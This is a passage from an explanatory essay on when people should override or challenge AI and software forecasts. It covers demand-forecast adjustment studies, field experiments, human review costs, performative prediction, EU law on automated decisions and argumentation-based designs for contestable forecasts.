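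For forecasts, it would make more sense to keep the probabilities and ask a second person only when the first person and the machine differ widely. If they are within 15 points of each other, an organisation could use the midpoint. Otherwise, it could ask a second forecaster and use the median of the three. If the person says 40%, the machine 70% and the second person 60%, the result is 60%. The median works like a majority vote because it falls above any cut-off exactly when at least two of the three forecasts do. Berger and colleagues did not test this version, and the 15 points are only an example. An organisation with a good record of past forecasts would probably do better to use that record for weighted pooling.

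### Changing the machine's forecast

The tree requires two people to override the machine's forecast, but in most companies that forecast demand for their products, one planner or one meeting can do it. Software produces a forecast, and staff review it and change it if they think it is wrong.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 such forecasts at four companies. At three of them, the staff's changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

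An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), measured each error as a percentage of actual sales. The three manufacturers were a drug company, a food company and a maker of household goods, and the fourth company was a retailer.

| Changes | Average error of the software's forecast | Average error after the change |
|---|---|---|
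| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% |

The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but raised the average error because a minority of them made forecasts much worse. Fildes and colleagues attribute this pattern to optimism, as planners expected promotions to sell more than they did. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, warn planners to beware of enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

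Another cause of the retailer's results is that its forecasters often raised the forecast to make sure the shops wouldn't run out. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 because that was a safe amount to stock. They had confused a forecast with a stocking decision, so scoring their numbers as forecasts is somewhat unfair. But other managers could easily have taken 550 as the expected sales and planned on it.

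The size of a change mattered because planners seem to have made large changes only when they had a good reason. This table shows how often changes above and below the median size were in the right direction.

| Changes | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

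A later study of one supply-chain company found much the same. It found that 51.3% of the company's changes to forecasts improved accuracy, and fewer than 45% of the smallest changes did, according to *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), a blog post by SAS, which sells forecasting software.

Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward changes, the remaining changes would have reduced the average error by more than 20 points, rather than the 3.6 points that all changes together achieved. But the 20 points seem to be the average for downward changes alone. Averaged over all 7,405 changes, the gain from the ban would have been about 9 points. That is still a large improvement, though they accept that most companies couldn't realistically ban every upward change.

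The software was also poor. Its methods were simple even by the standards of the time, and at the retailer, its forecasts were less accurate on average than repeating the previous week's sales. Some of the planners' successful changes may simply have corrected a bad model's errors, and a strong AI system would leave fewer errors to correct.

### Half model, half manager

In 1990 the marketing researchers Blattberg and Hoch proposed using an equally weighted average of the model's and the manager's forecasts, which limits overrides without forbidding them. Suppose the model predicts sales of 1,000, the manager predicts 1,200 and the company sells 1,080. The model's forecast is off by 80 and the manager's by 120, but their average of 1,100 is off by only 20.

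The average won't always do so well. In this example, it beats both forecasts only if sales are between 1,050 and 1,150. If the company sells 1,190, the manager misses by 10 and the average by 90. If it sells 980, the model misses by 20 and the average by 120. But the error of the averaged forecast is never larger than the mean of the two separate errors.

Blattberg and Hoch intended the rule for forecasts made independently. A manager who has already seen the model's forecast of 1,000 may have moved towards it, in which case halving the manager's change dampens it a second time. Fildes and colleagues tested the rule in this situation, along with other ways to limit overrides. The table gives the manufacturers' average errors on forecasts the researchers had set aside for the test.

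| Forecast used | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 32.3% | 52.6% |
| Planner's forecast | 42.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of the two | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Planner's forecast, ignoring the smallest half of changes | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| Learned correction | 32.9% | 28.6% |

Averaging reduced the damage from upward changes but lost most of the benefit of downward ones, which had generally been too cautious already. The learned correction did better by using past data to estimate how much of a planner's change to accept, separately for upward and downward changes. This is in effect weighted pooling, and it needs the same kind of record. A company without one could halve upward changes and accept downward ones in full, but it should first check that its planners are biased in the same direction as these were.

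Ignoring the smallest half of the changes reduced accuracy for both upward and downward changes. Many of the small downward changes were right, and the seriously damaging mistakes were large upward ones. So the argument for a minimum size is that it saves time. At the drug company, 17 review meetings a month took about 80 hours of managers' time.

Fildes and colleagues note that planners who know a formula will automatically shrink their changes may put in less effort, or exaggerate the changes to compensate. For example, if the forecast is 1,000, a manager who wants 1,200 and expects the company to halve the increase can enter 1,400.

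### Overrides in the field

Experiments inside retailers give mixed results, depending on what people changed and how the researchers measured success.

A car parts retailer used an algorithm to choose poorly selling products to remove. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the retailer's buyers rejected the algorithm's choices more than half the time. Kesavan and Kushwaha arranged for some stores to follow the buyers' overrides, and found that this significantly reduced profits. Their paper, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), also examines how the effect changed over a product's life cycle, so the average may not describe new and old products equally well.

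*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports the opposite result from an experiment at a spare-parts chain. Profits were 4.92% higher on average when merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm than when everything was automated.

One difference is that the buyers overturned the algorithm's decision, while the merchants changed one of its inputs and let it work out the rest. A person may know that a local garage is closing without knowing how many brake pads to order. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* gives some support to using human judgement as an input. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, an algorithm that used people's judgements in its training was more accurate than the usual practice of adjusting its output afterwards. But the two retail experiments also differed in the task and the algorithm, so they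 can't show that the way people intervened caused the opposite results.

Forecasts can also become more accurate without increasing profit. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a study of a bakery where AI forecasts became more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A shop that bakes exactly the expected number of loaves will sell out on about half of its days. The remedy is to bake a few more loaves than forecast, without changing the forecast.

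Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied the accuracy of demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold through a large Chinese online retailer. For some products people only designed the system, for others they intervened at the main steps of the forecast, and for others they took part in every step. Human involvement improved accuracy most for long-term forecasts with low uncertainty. It helped least, and could reduce accuracy, for short-term forecasts with high uncertainty.

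This is surprising, because managers often justify overrides by saying the situation is too uncertain for a machine. Another retail study, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, seems to support the managers. It reports that overrides improved results when there was little past data or the environment was very uncertain, but did harm when managers faced pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

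The two findings may be compatible, because "uncertain" can mean two things. Sales may vary at random, in which case a planner who reacts to every jump makes the forecast worse. Or sales may be hard to predict because the model lacks a fact that a person knows, such as a competitor's closure. An override can help only in the second case. This explanation is plausible, but neither study was designed to test it.

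### Why people want to change the number

People often reject an algorithm that forecasts better than they do, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes lose more confidence in it than they do in a person who makes similar ones. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports a related pattern in two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer. Managers reacted more strongly to errors from an AI system than to errors from a traditional model, and made larger adjustments when the AI did badly.

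Dietvorst's group also found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. Tightly limiting the size of their changes made little difference to that willingness.

Letting staff make small changes to a model's forecast may make them more willing to use it, but small changes are the least likely to contain useful information. They also do little harm to accuracy. If the changes are unrelated to the model's errors, they raise its Brier score by the average squared change, which is 0.0004 for changes of 2 percentage points and 0.04 for changes of 20 points. Letting staff move the forecast by 2 points is therefore worthwhile if they would otherwise ignore a good model, but it only wastes their time if they already use it. Either way, it gives them almost no influence over the decision, as does a small guaranteed weight in a pooled forecast.

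### Rules for overrides

An override should depend on a specific fact that the model didn't have. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes this as information that is not or cannot be digitised. A promotion that starts next month, a strike, a faulty data feed or a private conversation with a supplier may qualify. The planner should check that the model lacks the information. If the model has a search tool, its forecast may already reflect the same news, and adjusting for it again would count it twice.

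Several common reasons don't justify an override. One is that the number looks wrong. Fildes and Goodwin found that planners could find an explanation for almost every movement in a sales graph, including random ones, and that they paid far more attention to recent months than to earlier data. Another is that a mistake would have serious consequences. An official who raises the risk of a flood from 20% to 40% because missing a flood would be terrible repeats the retailer's mistake. It would be better to leave the forecast at 20% and order sandbags anyway.

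The minimum size of an override should depend on the decision. If a company orders stock in cases of 100, changing a forecast from 1,000 to 1,010 achieves nothing. For probabilities, a fixed minimum of 10 percentage points would be too crude, because raising a disaster's probability from 1% to 4% could justify new precautions, while moving from 50% to 53% rarely matters. If the organisation would do nothing differently after the change, the model's forecast stands. A minimum could tempt people to exaggerate, so they should write down their preferred number before checking whether the change is big enough.

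Writing down the reason for a change takes a minute or two and makes it possible to learn from the change later. In the survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three of the four systems had a place for notes, but planners couldn't use their notes to explain past changes to the researchers. The records would be easier to compare if forecasters chose a reason from a short list and added one sentence of detail. An entry might read: "Model 35%, changed to 55%. The regulator announced a hearing this morning, after the model's last update."

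When someone raises a sales forecast by a large amount, or changes a forecast in a way that would trigger an expensive decision, a second person could make a separate forecast before seeing the first person's reason. This is the tree's main safeguard applied to overrides, where nobody has tested it.

Finally, the organisation has to keep the model's original forecast and score it alongside the changed one. Many systems keep only the final number, which makes it impossible to tell whether the override helped. Scoring the midpoint between the two forecasts takes little extra work and shows whether people are adjusting in the right direction but too far.

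One result is little evidence of a planner's skill. If 14 of a planner's first 20 overrides improve the forecast, that is encouraging, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 6% of the time. The organisation should look at the average error as well as the number of successes, because the manufacturers' upward changes lowered the median error while a few very bad ones raised the average by 10 points. Reviewing the worst misses is a good use of a planner's time, especially as planners didn't seem to learn from them unaided. When the manufacturers made an upward change after a change in the wrong direction, the new change was also in the wrong direction 43% of the time.

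## When human challenge is worth the delay

An override lets one insider change a number in minutes. Contestation takes longer because it gives other people a real chance to change the result by disputing the forecast, the reasons for it or the question itself. AI has made this delay more noticeable. A week of argument adds a third to the wait when a human panel takes three weeks to produce a forecast, but it is almost the entire wait when a bot takes five minutes.

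There are several arguments for accepting the delay anyway. Some support debating individual forecasts, but others support debating only the question beforehand or the decision afterwards.

### Errors the forecaster can't see

A bot can't correct for missing evidence unless it detects the gap. According to de Neufville, AI forecasters can't always open web pages that people can read, and they sometimes apply probability wrongly or miss connections. A bot that can't open a port authority's notices may misjudge every question about that port, and a local shipping agent might immediately see why. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes a similar argument about government AI: a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error. Fixing that error also improves later decisions, so a challenge can be worth far more than the improvement to the original case.

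Waiting can also produce evidence that didn't exist before. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) imagines a tweet that looks like a death threat until later posts show the recipient had just lured the sender to a surprise party. But a forecast has to arrive before the event, so forecasters can't wait for the full context the way a moderator sometimes can.

The best evidence that discussion improves forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's forecasting tournament in each of its four years. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to online teams of about 10 to 15, who could share news and debate the odds. The teams were more accurate every year. However, the forecasters were discussing questions with each other rather than responding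 to an outside challenge, and nobody started with a strong AI forecast.

The project's researchers estimated that more than half of the gains from teamwork, training and grouping the best forecasters together came from reducing noise, meaning random variation in people's judgements. Averaging separate forecasts also reduces noise and takes almost no time, so a meeting about whether 60% feels too high may achieve no more than averaging would. But averaging can't so easily supply a fact that none of the forecasters had. A challenge is therefore most likely to justify a delay when the challenger knows something new.

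Review can also make a good forecast worse. In *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm*, Collins quotes Tetlock's account of adjusting an algorithm's predictions by hand. Tetlock says he would have come second if he had accepted them, but his changes dropped him to about 35th. This is one person's recollection, and the algorithm was itself combining human forecasts. But if Tetlock's changes can make the results this much worse, an ordinary review committee shouldn't assume that its own changes are improvements.

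### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives two modern examples. A prediction of heavy traffic can turn out wrong because drivers avoid the road, and a site's prediction of what people will watch can come true because they watch what it recommends.

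According to the Institute for Ethics in AI (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are often instruments of power that help bring about the events they predict. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, shares some of her unease because the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind AI forecasts.

Accuracy scores can't settle this objection. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors hear that it is probably safe, and a 99% chance if they hear that it is doomed. A published forecast of either 5% or 99% would then be correct. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which gives 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. Lower is better, so the forecaster who starts the bank run can expect the better score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues more generally that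 calibrated predictions of this kind are always achievable but not always desirable, so someone has to consider a forecast's effects before it is published.

Asking a different question can often avoid the problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Policymakers can then choose whether to impose distancing without making that forecast false.

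Astral Codex Ten points out that such conditional forecasts can mix a policy's effects with those of the circumstances that led to it. If cities impose distancing only when hospitals are already filling up, deaths may well be higher in those cities even if distancing saves lives. Forecasting many combinations of background conditions might separate the two, and at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. It is therefore still useful for a person to ask whether a predicted difference is due to the policy.

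The effect also varies a lot with the audience. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) finds that public odds have the most influence in financial markets, where the people reading the odds also set the prices. In an election, donors and journalists also respond to polls and debates, and a prediction of certain victory may keep the favourite's supporters at home. A company's private rainfall forecast doesn't affect the rain. This argument therefore supports a delay only before publishing forecasts that could sway the people they describe.

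### Choosing the question and the acceptable error

Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid ethics when they accept a hypothesis. Because evidence is never conclusive, they have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, compared a batch of polio vaccine with a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Both might have the same chance of being sound, and that chance might be high enough to accept the bearings but not the vaccine. He argued that scientists should state probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The acceptable risk depends on whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and the statement that it is free of live virus doesn't include that information.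 Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument succeeds, since even a forecaster who only states probabilities has to decide which evidence to check and when to stop looking.

For forecasting, Jeffrey's division of labour mostly works, and it shows where the values come in. Suppose an action costs C and prevents a loss of L if the event happens. Acting is worthwhile when the event's probability is above

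t = C / L

If opening a flood shelter costs 200 units and prevents a loss L of 1,000, the threshold t is 20%. A fast bot can supply the probability, but it has no authority to decide how much a flooded home or a death should count towards L.

Choosing a question also involves values, and small differences in wording matter. For an Astral Codex Ten question about the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. The rate of colds might mean the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one, and a funder might care more about days off work than about either.

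These reasons justify a long argument, but it needs to happen only once. A health agency can spend a month consulting people about when to close schools, then act within an hour of the forecast crossing the threshold. On the June 2026 panel that Harvard Kennedy School reported on, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute made the related suggestion that researchers start with the questions policymakers care about, rather than the academic literature, and then ask how forecasting can help. If AI makes forecasts easy to produce, choosing the question is a better use of scarce human time than checking each answer.

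### Reasons, objections and who gets heard

Susser argues that a judgement about a person has a social purpose as well as a factual one. People expect whoever decides about a loan or a prison sentence to be deliberate, impartial and accountable, and a faster process may be none of these. Speeding up one part of the process can also create work or delay in another. If a lender saves an hour by automating its refusals, and a wrongly refused customer then spends three weeks getting the decision reversed, the lender will count only the hour it saved. Susser claims only that speed isn't neutral, not that it is always bad.

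This argument holds however accurate bots become, because someone refused a loan over a predicted default has a claim to know why even if the prediction is right. It is weaker for forecasts of events, which rarely single anyone out. But if a forecast leads an agency to flood a farmer's fields to protect a city, the farmer has much the same claim as the loan applicant.

People need time to check the reasons behind a forecast, even when AI can produce them in minutes. One of the AI forecasts about colds took five minutes and came with four main arguments and 212 sources. Harford warns that experts and language models are both good at producing plausible justifications.

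A right to object also favours people who are good at objecting. Mellers and colleagues note that teams listen to their most confident members, especially when the members are strangers. Discussion improves accuracy when the confident members are also accurate, but an organisation often can't tell in advance whether they are. Tetlock told the Harvard panel that high-status forecasters have little incentive to state explicit numbers, because the best they can do is tie with everyone else. Many prefer a phrase like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. A senior official can use such a phrase to attack a bot's 30% forecast without ever being wrong. Requiring challengers to state their own probability removes that advantage, but challengers with staff and lawyers would still have an advantage over those without.

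Even a sincere challenger may object to a forecast only because they dislike it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement was funding heavily. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where such systems are reliable, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time they really challenged his worldview. His reason may well be correct, since there is little data on how these systems handle unprecedented events, but someone with a stake in the answer would give the same reason.

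### Who answers for the decision

Mellers, McCoy, Lu and Tetlock doubted in 2023 that people would relinquish control of geopolitical forecasting to algorithms any time soon, "nor do we think they should". Their reasons were that missed forecasts can lead to mass casualties and that the data are poor. Analysts have only one Syrian civil war to learn from, and even close precedents for a Russian nuclear threat, such as the Cuban missile crisis, took place in very different circumstances. They wanted algorithms to help people by pooling forecasts, pointing out overlooked evidence and correcting errors in reasoning.

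Part of this case has weakened. In 2023 no bot could match a team of good human forecasters. By June 2026 Tetlock told the Harvard panel that it was strange to spend so much time improving human probability judgement when AI might soon equal or surpass the best people. Emerson Brooking said in the Atlantic Council's *AI and the future*, published before the parity results of July 2026, that policymakers would be very poorly served by asking a language model what will happen next. His warning is still reasonable for vague questions typed into a chatbot, but it no longer applies to the best forecasting systems.

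Responsibility is still a reason to keep humans in charge, because a bot can't resign, testify to an inquiry or lose an election. Juliette Kayyem raised this concern on the panel, but she demanded human responsibility for the decision, not for the forecast. She also judges disaster management by the harm it avoids, so 4,000 deaths count as a success if the alternative was 100,000. By that standard, officials who spend the first day of an emergency arguing about a probability may do more harm than a slightly wrong forecast would.

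A fast forecast can give officials more time to deliberate. If a storm is ten days away and a panel takes seven days to produce a forecast, officials have three days left to decide, whereas a forecast produced in half an hour leaves them nearly all ten. De Neufville argues that a probability is hard to use on its own, and that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds. Officials could use the extra week to ask for forecasts under different plans, which would usually be more useful than debating whether the first number should have been 35% or 40%.

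Another reason Harford gives for going slowly is that people learn from making a forecast, much as a student learns from writing an essay. Tetlock and his co-authors have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An organisation can get this benefit without delaying decisions by having its staff forecast regularly alongside the bot.

### What a review is worth

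Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how often reviews change decisions, how much each change saves and how much the delay costs. In an invented example, a relief agency uses a bot's outbreak forecasts to decide which districts get medical supplies. Human reviewers change 8% of its decisions, and each change saves 50 units of money on average, so review saves an average of 0.08 × 50 = 4 units per case. Reviewing every case therefore gains 1 unit per case if the delay costs 3 units, but loses 2 if the delay costs 6.

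Suppose the agency can identify the half of its cases where review is most useful, and that these contain 90% of the useful changes. Reviewing only these cases is worth 3.6 units, averaged over all cases, and costs half as much as reviewing every case.

| Policy | Value per case | Net gain if a review costs 3 | Net gain if a review costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Review the most useful half | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

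Even if the delay from each review causes a loss of 6 units, selective review is worthwhile, because it covers only half the cases. The loss averages 3 units per case, and selective review gains more than that. Reviewing the other half would gain only 0.4 units per case, or 0.8 per additional review, so reviewing everything is better only if the delay from each review causes a loss of less than 0.8 units.

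The 50 units must be an average over all changes, including harmful ones. If reviewers improve 8% of decisions but worsen another 3% by the same amount, the value falls to 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and reviewing everything is no longer worthwhile even at a cost of 3. But a review that uncovers a broken data source may be worth far more than 50, because it prevents the same mistake in later cases.

Delay also makes the forecast worse, because news arrives while people argue. The Good Judgment Project gave recent forecasts more weight for this reason. The obvious remedy is to rerun the bot with the objection and the latest news when the dispute ends, since this takes only minutes.

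A much better forecaster can be worth waiting for. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But reviewers who are no better than the bot can justify a delay only by bringing new information.

### Triggers for a review

The agency still has to work out which half of its cases to review. A review changes the decision only if it moves the forecast across the threshold t. If the revised forecast r is correct, switching to the better action saves |r − t| × L, so the saving grows with the distance between the revised forecast and the threshold.

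With the flood shelter, where t is 20% and L is 1,000, suppose a review is equally likely to raise or lower the forecast by a given amount:

| Forecast before review | Size of the revision | Average saving from the review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 10 |
| 20% | 10 points | 50 |
| 35% | 10 points | 0 |
| 35% | 25 points | 50 |

**Forecasts near the threshold.** A forecast of 35% that might move by 10 points needs no review, because the agency will open the shelter either way. A forecast of 20% that might move by 10 points does need review. If it could only move by 2, the review will often change the decision but improve the expected outcome very little, because both actions are then almost equally good. People tend to argue longest about close calls, though many of those arguments offer too little benefit to justify the delay.

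**Large disagreement.** A wide gap between a person's separate forecast and the bot's suggests that a review could change the forecast a lot, though nobody knows in advance how much. In the last row of the table, the forecast is well above the threshold but still deserves a review. Agreement is less informative, since two forecasters may have read the same mistaken report.

The agency should delay for human challenge when acting is harder to undo than waiting. If it can easily recall supplies, it should send them at once and review the decision afterwards. A later review can't undo the demolition of a dam, so the challenge should come first there. But waiting can be irreversible too, because a town can't evacuate after the flood. Sometimes a partial step, such as moving hospital patients first, allows time to review the rest.

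Human challenge is also worth the delay when the bot has no record on similar questions, as with the AI treaty, or when the agency intends to publish the forecast to the people whose behaviour it predicts.

Every review also needs a deadline. In the relief example, the selected reviews are worth 3.6 / 0.5 = 7.2 units each. If each day of delay costs 2 units, a review that takes more than about three and a half days loses money. The agency could allow three days, or perhaps an hour for a storm, after which the latest forecast stands unless the reviewers have changed it.

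Triggers miss errors that the person and the bot share, and the agency can't know that it is catching 90% of the useful changes unless it also reviews some cases that set off no trigger. Reviewing a random one in twenty of these would let it estimate the share it catches with little extra work. It could do so after acting on them, to avoid any delay.

### What the law requires

European law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions, but mostly when the decision is about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention,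 give their point of view and contest the decision. The article sets no time limit for a challenge and no standard for the reviewer to apply.

A forecast can itself count as a decision under this article. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score estimating how likely a person is to repay, if a lender draws strongly on that score. The same reasoning could apply to a forecast that a particular tenant will miss the rent.

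The EU AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output. For most of these systems, people who are significantly harmed by a decision based on the output also have a right to an explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This is weaker than a right to contest, because the organisation can explain the decision and leave it unchanged.

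The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Outside the EU, Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions. In the United States, the laws behind many federal programmes require notice and a chance to be heard, according to Lawfare. These rights also belong mainly to people challenging decisions made about them.

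Most forecasts of events, such as petrol prices, a coup or next winter's flu cases, fall outside these rules because they aren't decisions about individuals, even if millions of people feel the consequences. However, a forecasting system that is a safety component of a water supply could count as high-risk and need human oversight, though the right to an explanation doesn't cover such systems. People harmed by a public authority's decision may be able to challenge it in court, but the judge will normally ask whether the authority acted lawfully, and won't usually decide whether a 30% forecast should have been 20%. An organisation that wants outsiders to be able to dispute its event forecasts will usually have to give them that right itself.

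## Making a forecast open to dispute

Someone who thinks a forecast of 65% is too high needs to see how the forecaster reached it and to know that a good objection will change it. Ordinary language models don't offer that assurance. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) notes that a user can argue with a model by prompting it, but its answers vary at random, so nothing guarantees that correcting a mistake will have the intended effect.

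Contestable AI by design means building ways to dispute a system's outputs into it from the start. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) cites two papers on the idea, Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* and *Contestable AI by design* by Alfrink and colleagues. For a forecast, much of the design work is deciding what to publish alongside the number. The table gives an invented example.

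| Part of the record | Example | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Will the Mill Street bridge be open to cars in both directions at noon on 1 June, according to the council's website? | The bus company needs to know about buses, which may return earlier |
| Base rate | The council finished 7 of its last 20 bridge repairs on time | Most of those repairs were much larger |
| Sources | The contractor's schedule, dated 10 January | The contractor has since replaced it |
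| Reasons | The schedule leaves two spare weeks, but heavy rain is likely in May | Rain doesn't stop this kind of work |
| Earlier versions | 40% on 1 February, 65% on 20 February | The forecast rose only because of the schedule |
| Rule for changes | The forecaster recalculates within a day of accepting an objection | The forecaster shouldn't be the only judge of objections |

An organisation can easily leave out the last row, and then it can agree with a challenger that the schedule was out of date but still keep the forecast at 65%. To prevent this, it could commit to rerunning the bot without the bad source, collecting new estimates from its forecasters, or recalculating the forecast by a published formula. It should also name someone other than the forecaster to rule on objections.

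### Claims that support or attack a forecast

Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, has such a formula. The forecast is a claim at the top of a tree. The arguments below it support or attack the claim, and further arguments can support or attack those. Every argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1.

A rule called DF-QuAD turns these into a final strength for the claim. It first combines the supporters into one number:

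s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

It combines the attackers into a number a in the same way. If the claim has a starting strength of b, its final strength is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is larger than a

b − b(a − s) if a is larger than s

Suppose the claim that the bridge will be open starts with a strength of 0.5. The contractor's schedule supports it with a strength of 0.6, and the likely rain attacks it with a strength of 0.3. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.65. A resident then shows that the schedule is out of date, and a reviewer cuts its strength to 0.2. The attack is now stronger than the support, so the final strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.45.

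The resident could instead add the objection to the tree as an argument that attacks the schedule. If the objection's strength is two-thirds, it also reduces the schedule's strength from 0.6 to 0.2. This makes a better record because later readers can see the objection and dispute it.

Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument for the claim never lowers the forecast, and strengthening an argument against it never raises the forecast. But the forecast may not change at all. If one attacking argument has a strength of 1, the combined strength of the attacking arguments is 1 however strong the others are, so a challenger can discredit any of the others without changing the forecast. The quadratic energy model, a different formula, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

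Neither version checks whether an objection is correct. A person who just wants a lower number can get one by reducing the schedule's strength, so the organisation needs a reviewer as well as a formula.

Oddly, adding more arguments to both sides also moves the claim back toward its starting strength, because both combined strengths approach 1. With five supporters of strength 0.6 and five attackers of strength 0.3, the combined strengths are 0.99 and 0.83, and the claim ends at 0.58 rather than 0.65.

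### Why a strength is not a probability

A final strength of 0.65 doesn't mean that such claims come true 65% of the time, because DF-QuAD contains no information about how often anything happens except what people put into the starting strengths.

The problem is clear with a rare event. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and the organisation uses this as the claim's starting strength. A supporting argument of strength 0.6 and an attacking argument of strength 0.3 then raise it to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 33.5%. If the same arguments justify moving from 50% to 65%, their evidence is about 1.86 times as likely when the event will happen as when it won't. By Bayes' rule, that evidence should raise 5% to only about 9%.

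Starting every claim at 0.5 avoids this exaggeration but ignores the base rate. The organisation could instead record final strengths and outcomes, and use that record to convert new strengths into probabilities. If claims with a strength of around 0.65 have come true 40% of the time, it should publish 40%. This requires many resolved questions, and until the organisation has them, the tree is more useful for showing which way an objection should move the forecast than for calculating the new number.

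### Arguments that limit people's forecasts

*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) proposes a system in which people make their own forecasts and the tree of arguments only limits what they can enter.

A group starts with a base-rate forecast and a time limit. In the paper's example, the forecast is a 15% chance that Japan will cancel or postpone the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. Someone then proposes 75%, because a poll shows that most Japanese people want the Games cancelled. Others add arguments that 75% is too high or too low, and further arguments for and against those. Everyone votes on these further arguments. The software uses each person's votes to calculate a confidence score, which is the average strength of the arguments for raising the forecast minus the average strength of those for lowering it.

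A person with a score of −0.5 has to forecast less than 75%, but no less than half of that, 37.5%. The software blocks any other forecast until the person changes it, changes their votes or adds an argument. Everyone then has to vote on the new argument, and a forecast the software had accepted may become unacceptable. So one person with a good objection can make the whole group reconsider, but this can take a lot of everyone's time.

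The rules also give considerable power to whoever makes the proposal. Someone who thinks the original 15% was right needs a score of −0.8 or below, because returning to 15% means cutting the proposed 75% by four-fifths. If nobody adds an argument for raising or lowering the proposal, the group has to forecast 75%.

Irwin and colleagues tested the rules by replaying four debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The debates contained 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments from 242 users. The users hadn't voted on one another's arguments, so the researchers used software to infer about 4,700 votes from what they had written. If someone hadn't mentioned an argument, the software entered a neutral vote. The rules rejected 82% of the forecasts, and the software replaced each with the nearest acceptable one. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

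| Debate | Original forecasts | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1187 | 0.1013 |
| Second | 0.1741 | 0.2160 |
| Third | 0.0227 | 0.0121 |
| Fourth | 0.5518 | 0.5263 |
| Plain average | 0.2168 | 0.2139 |

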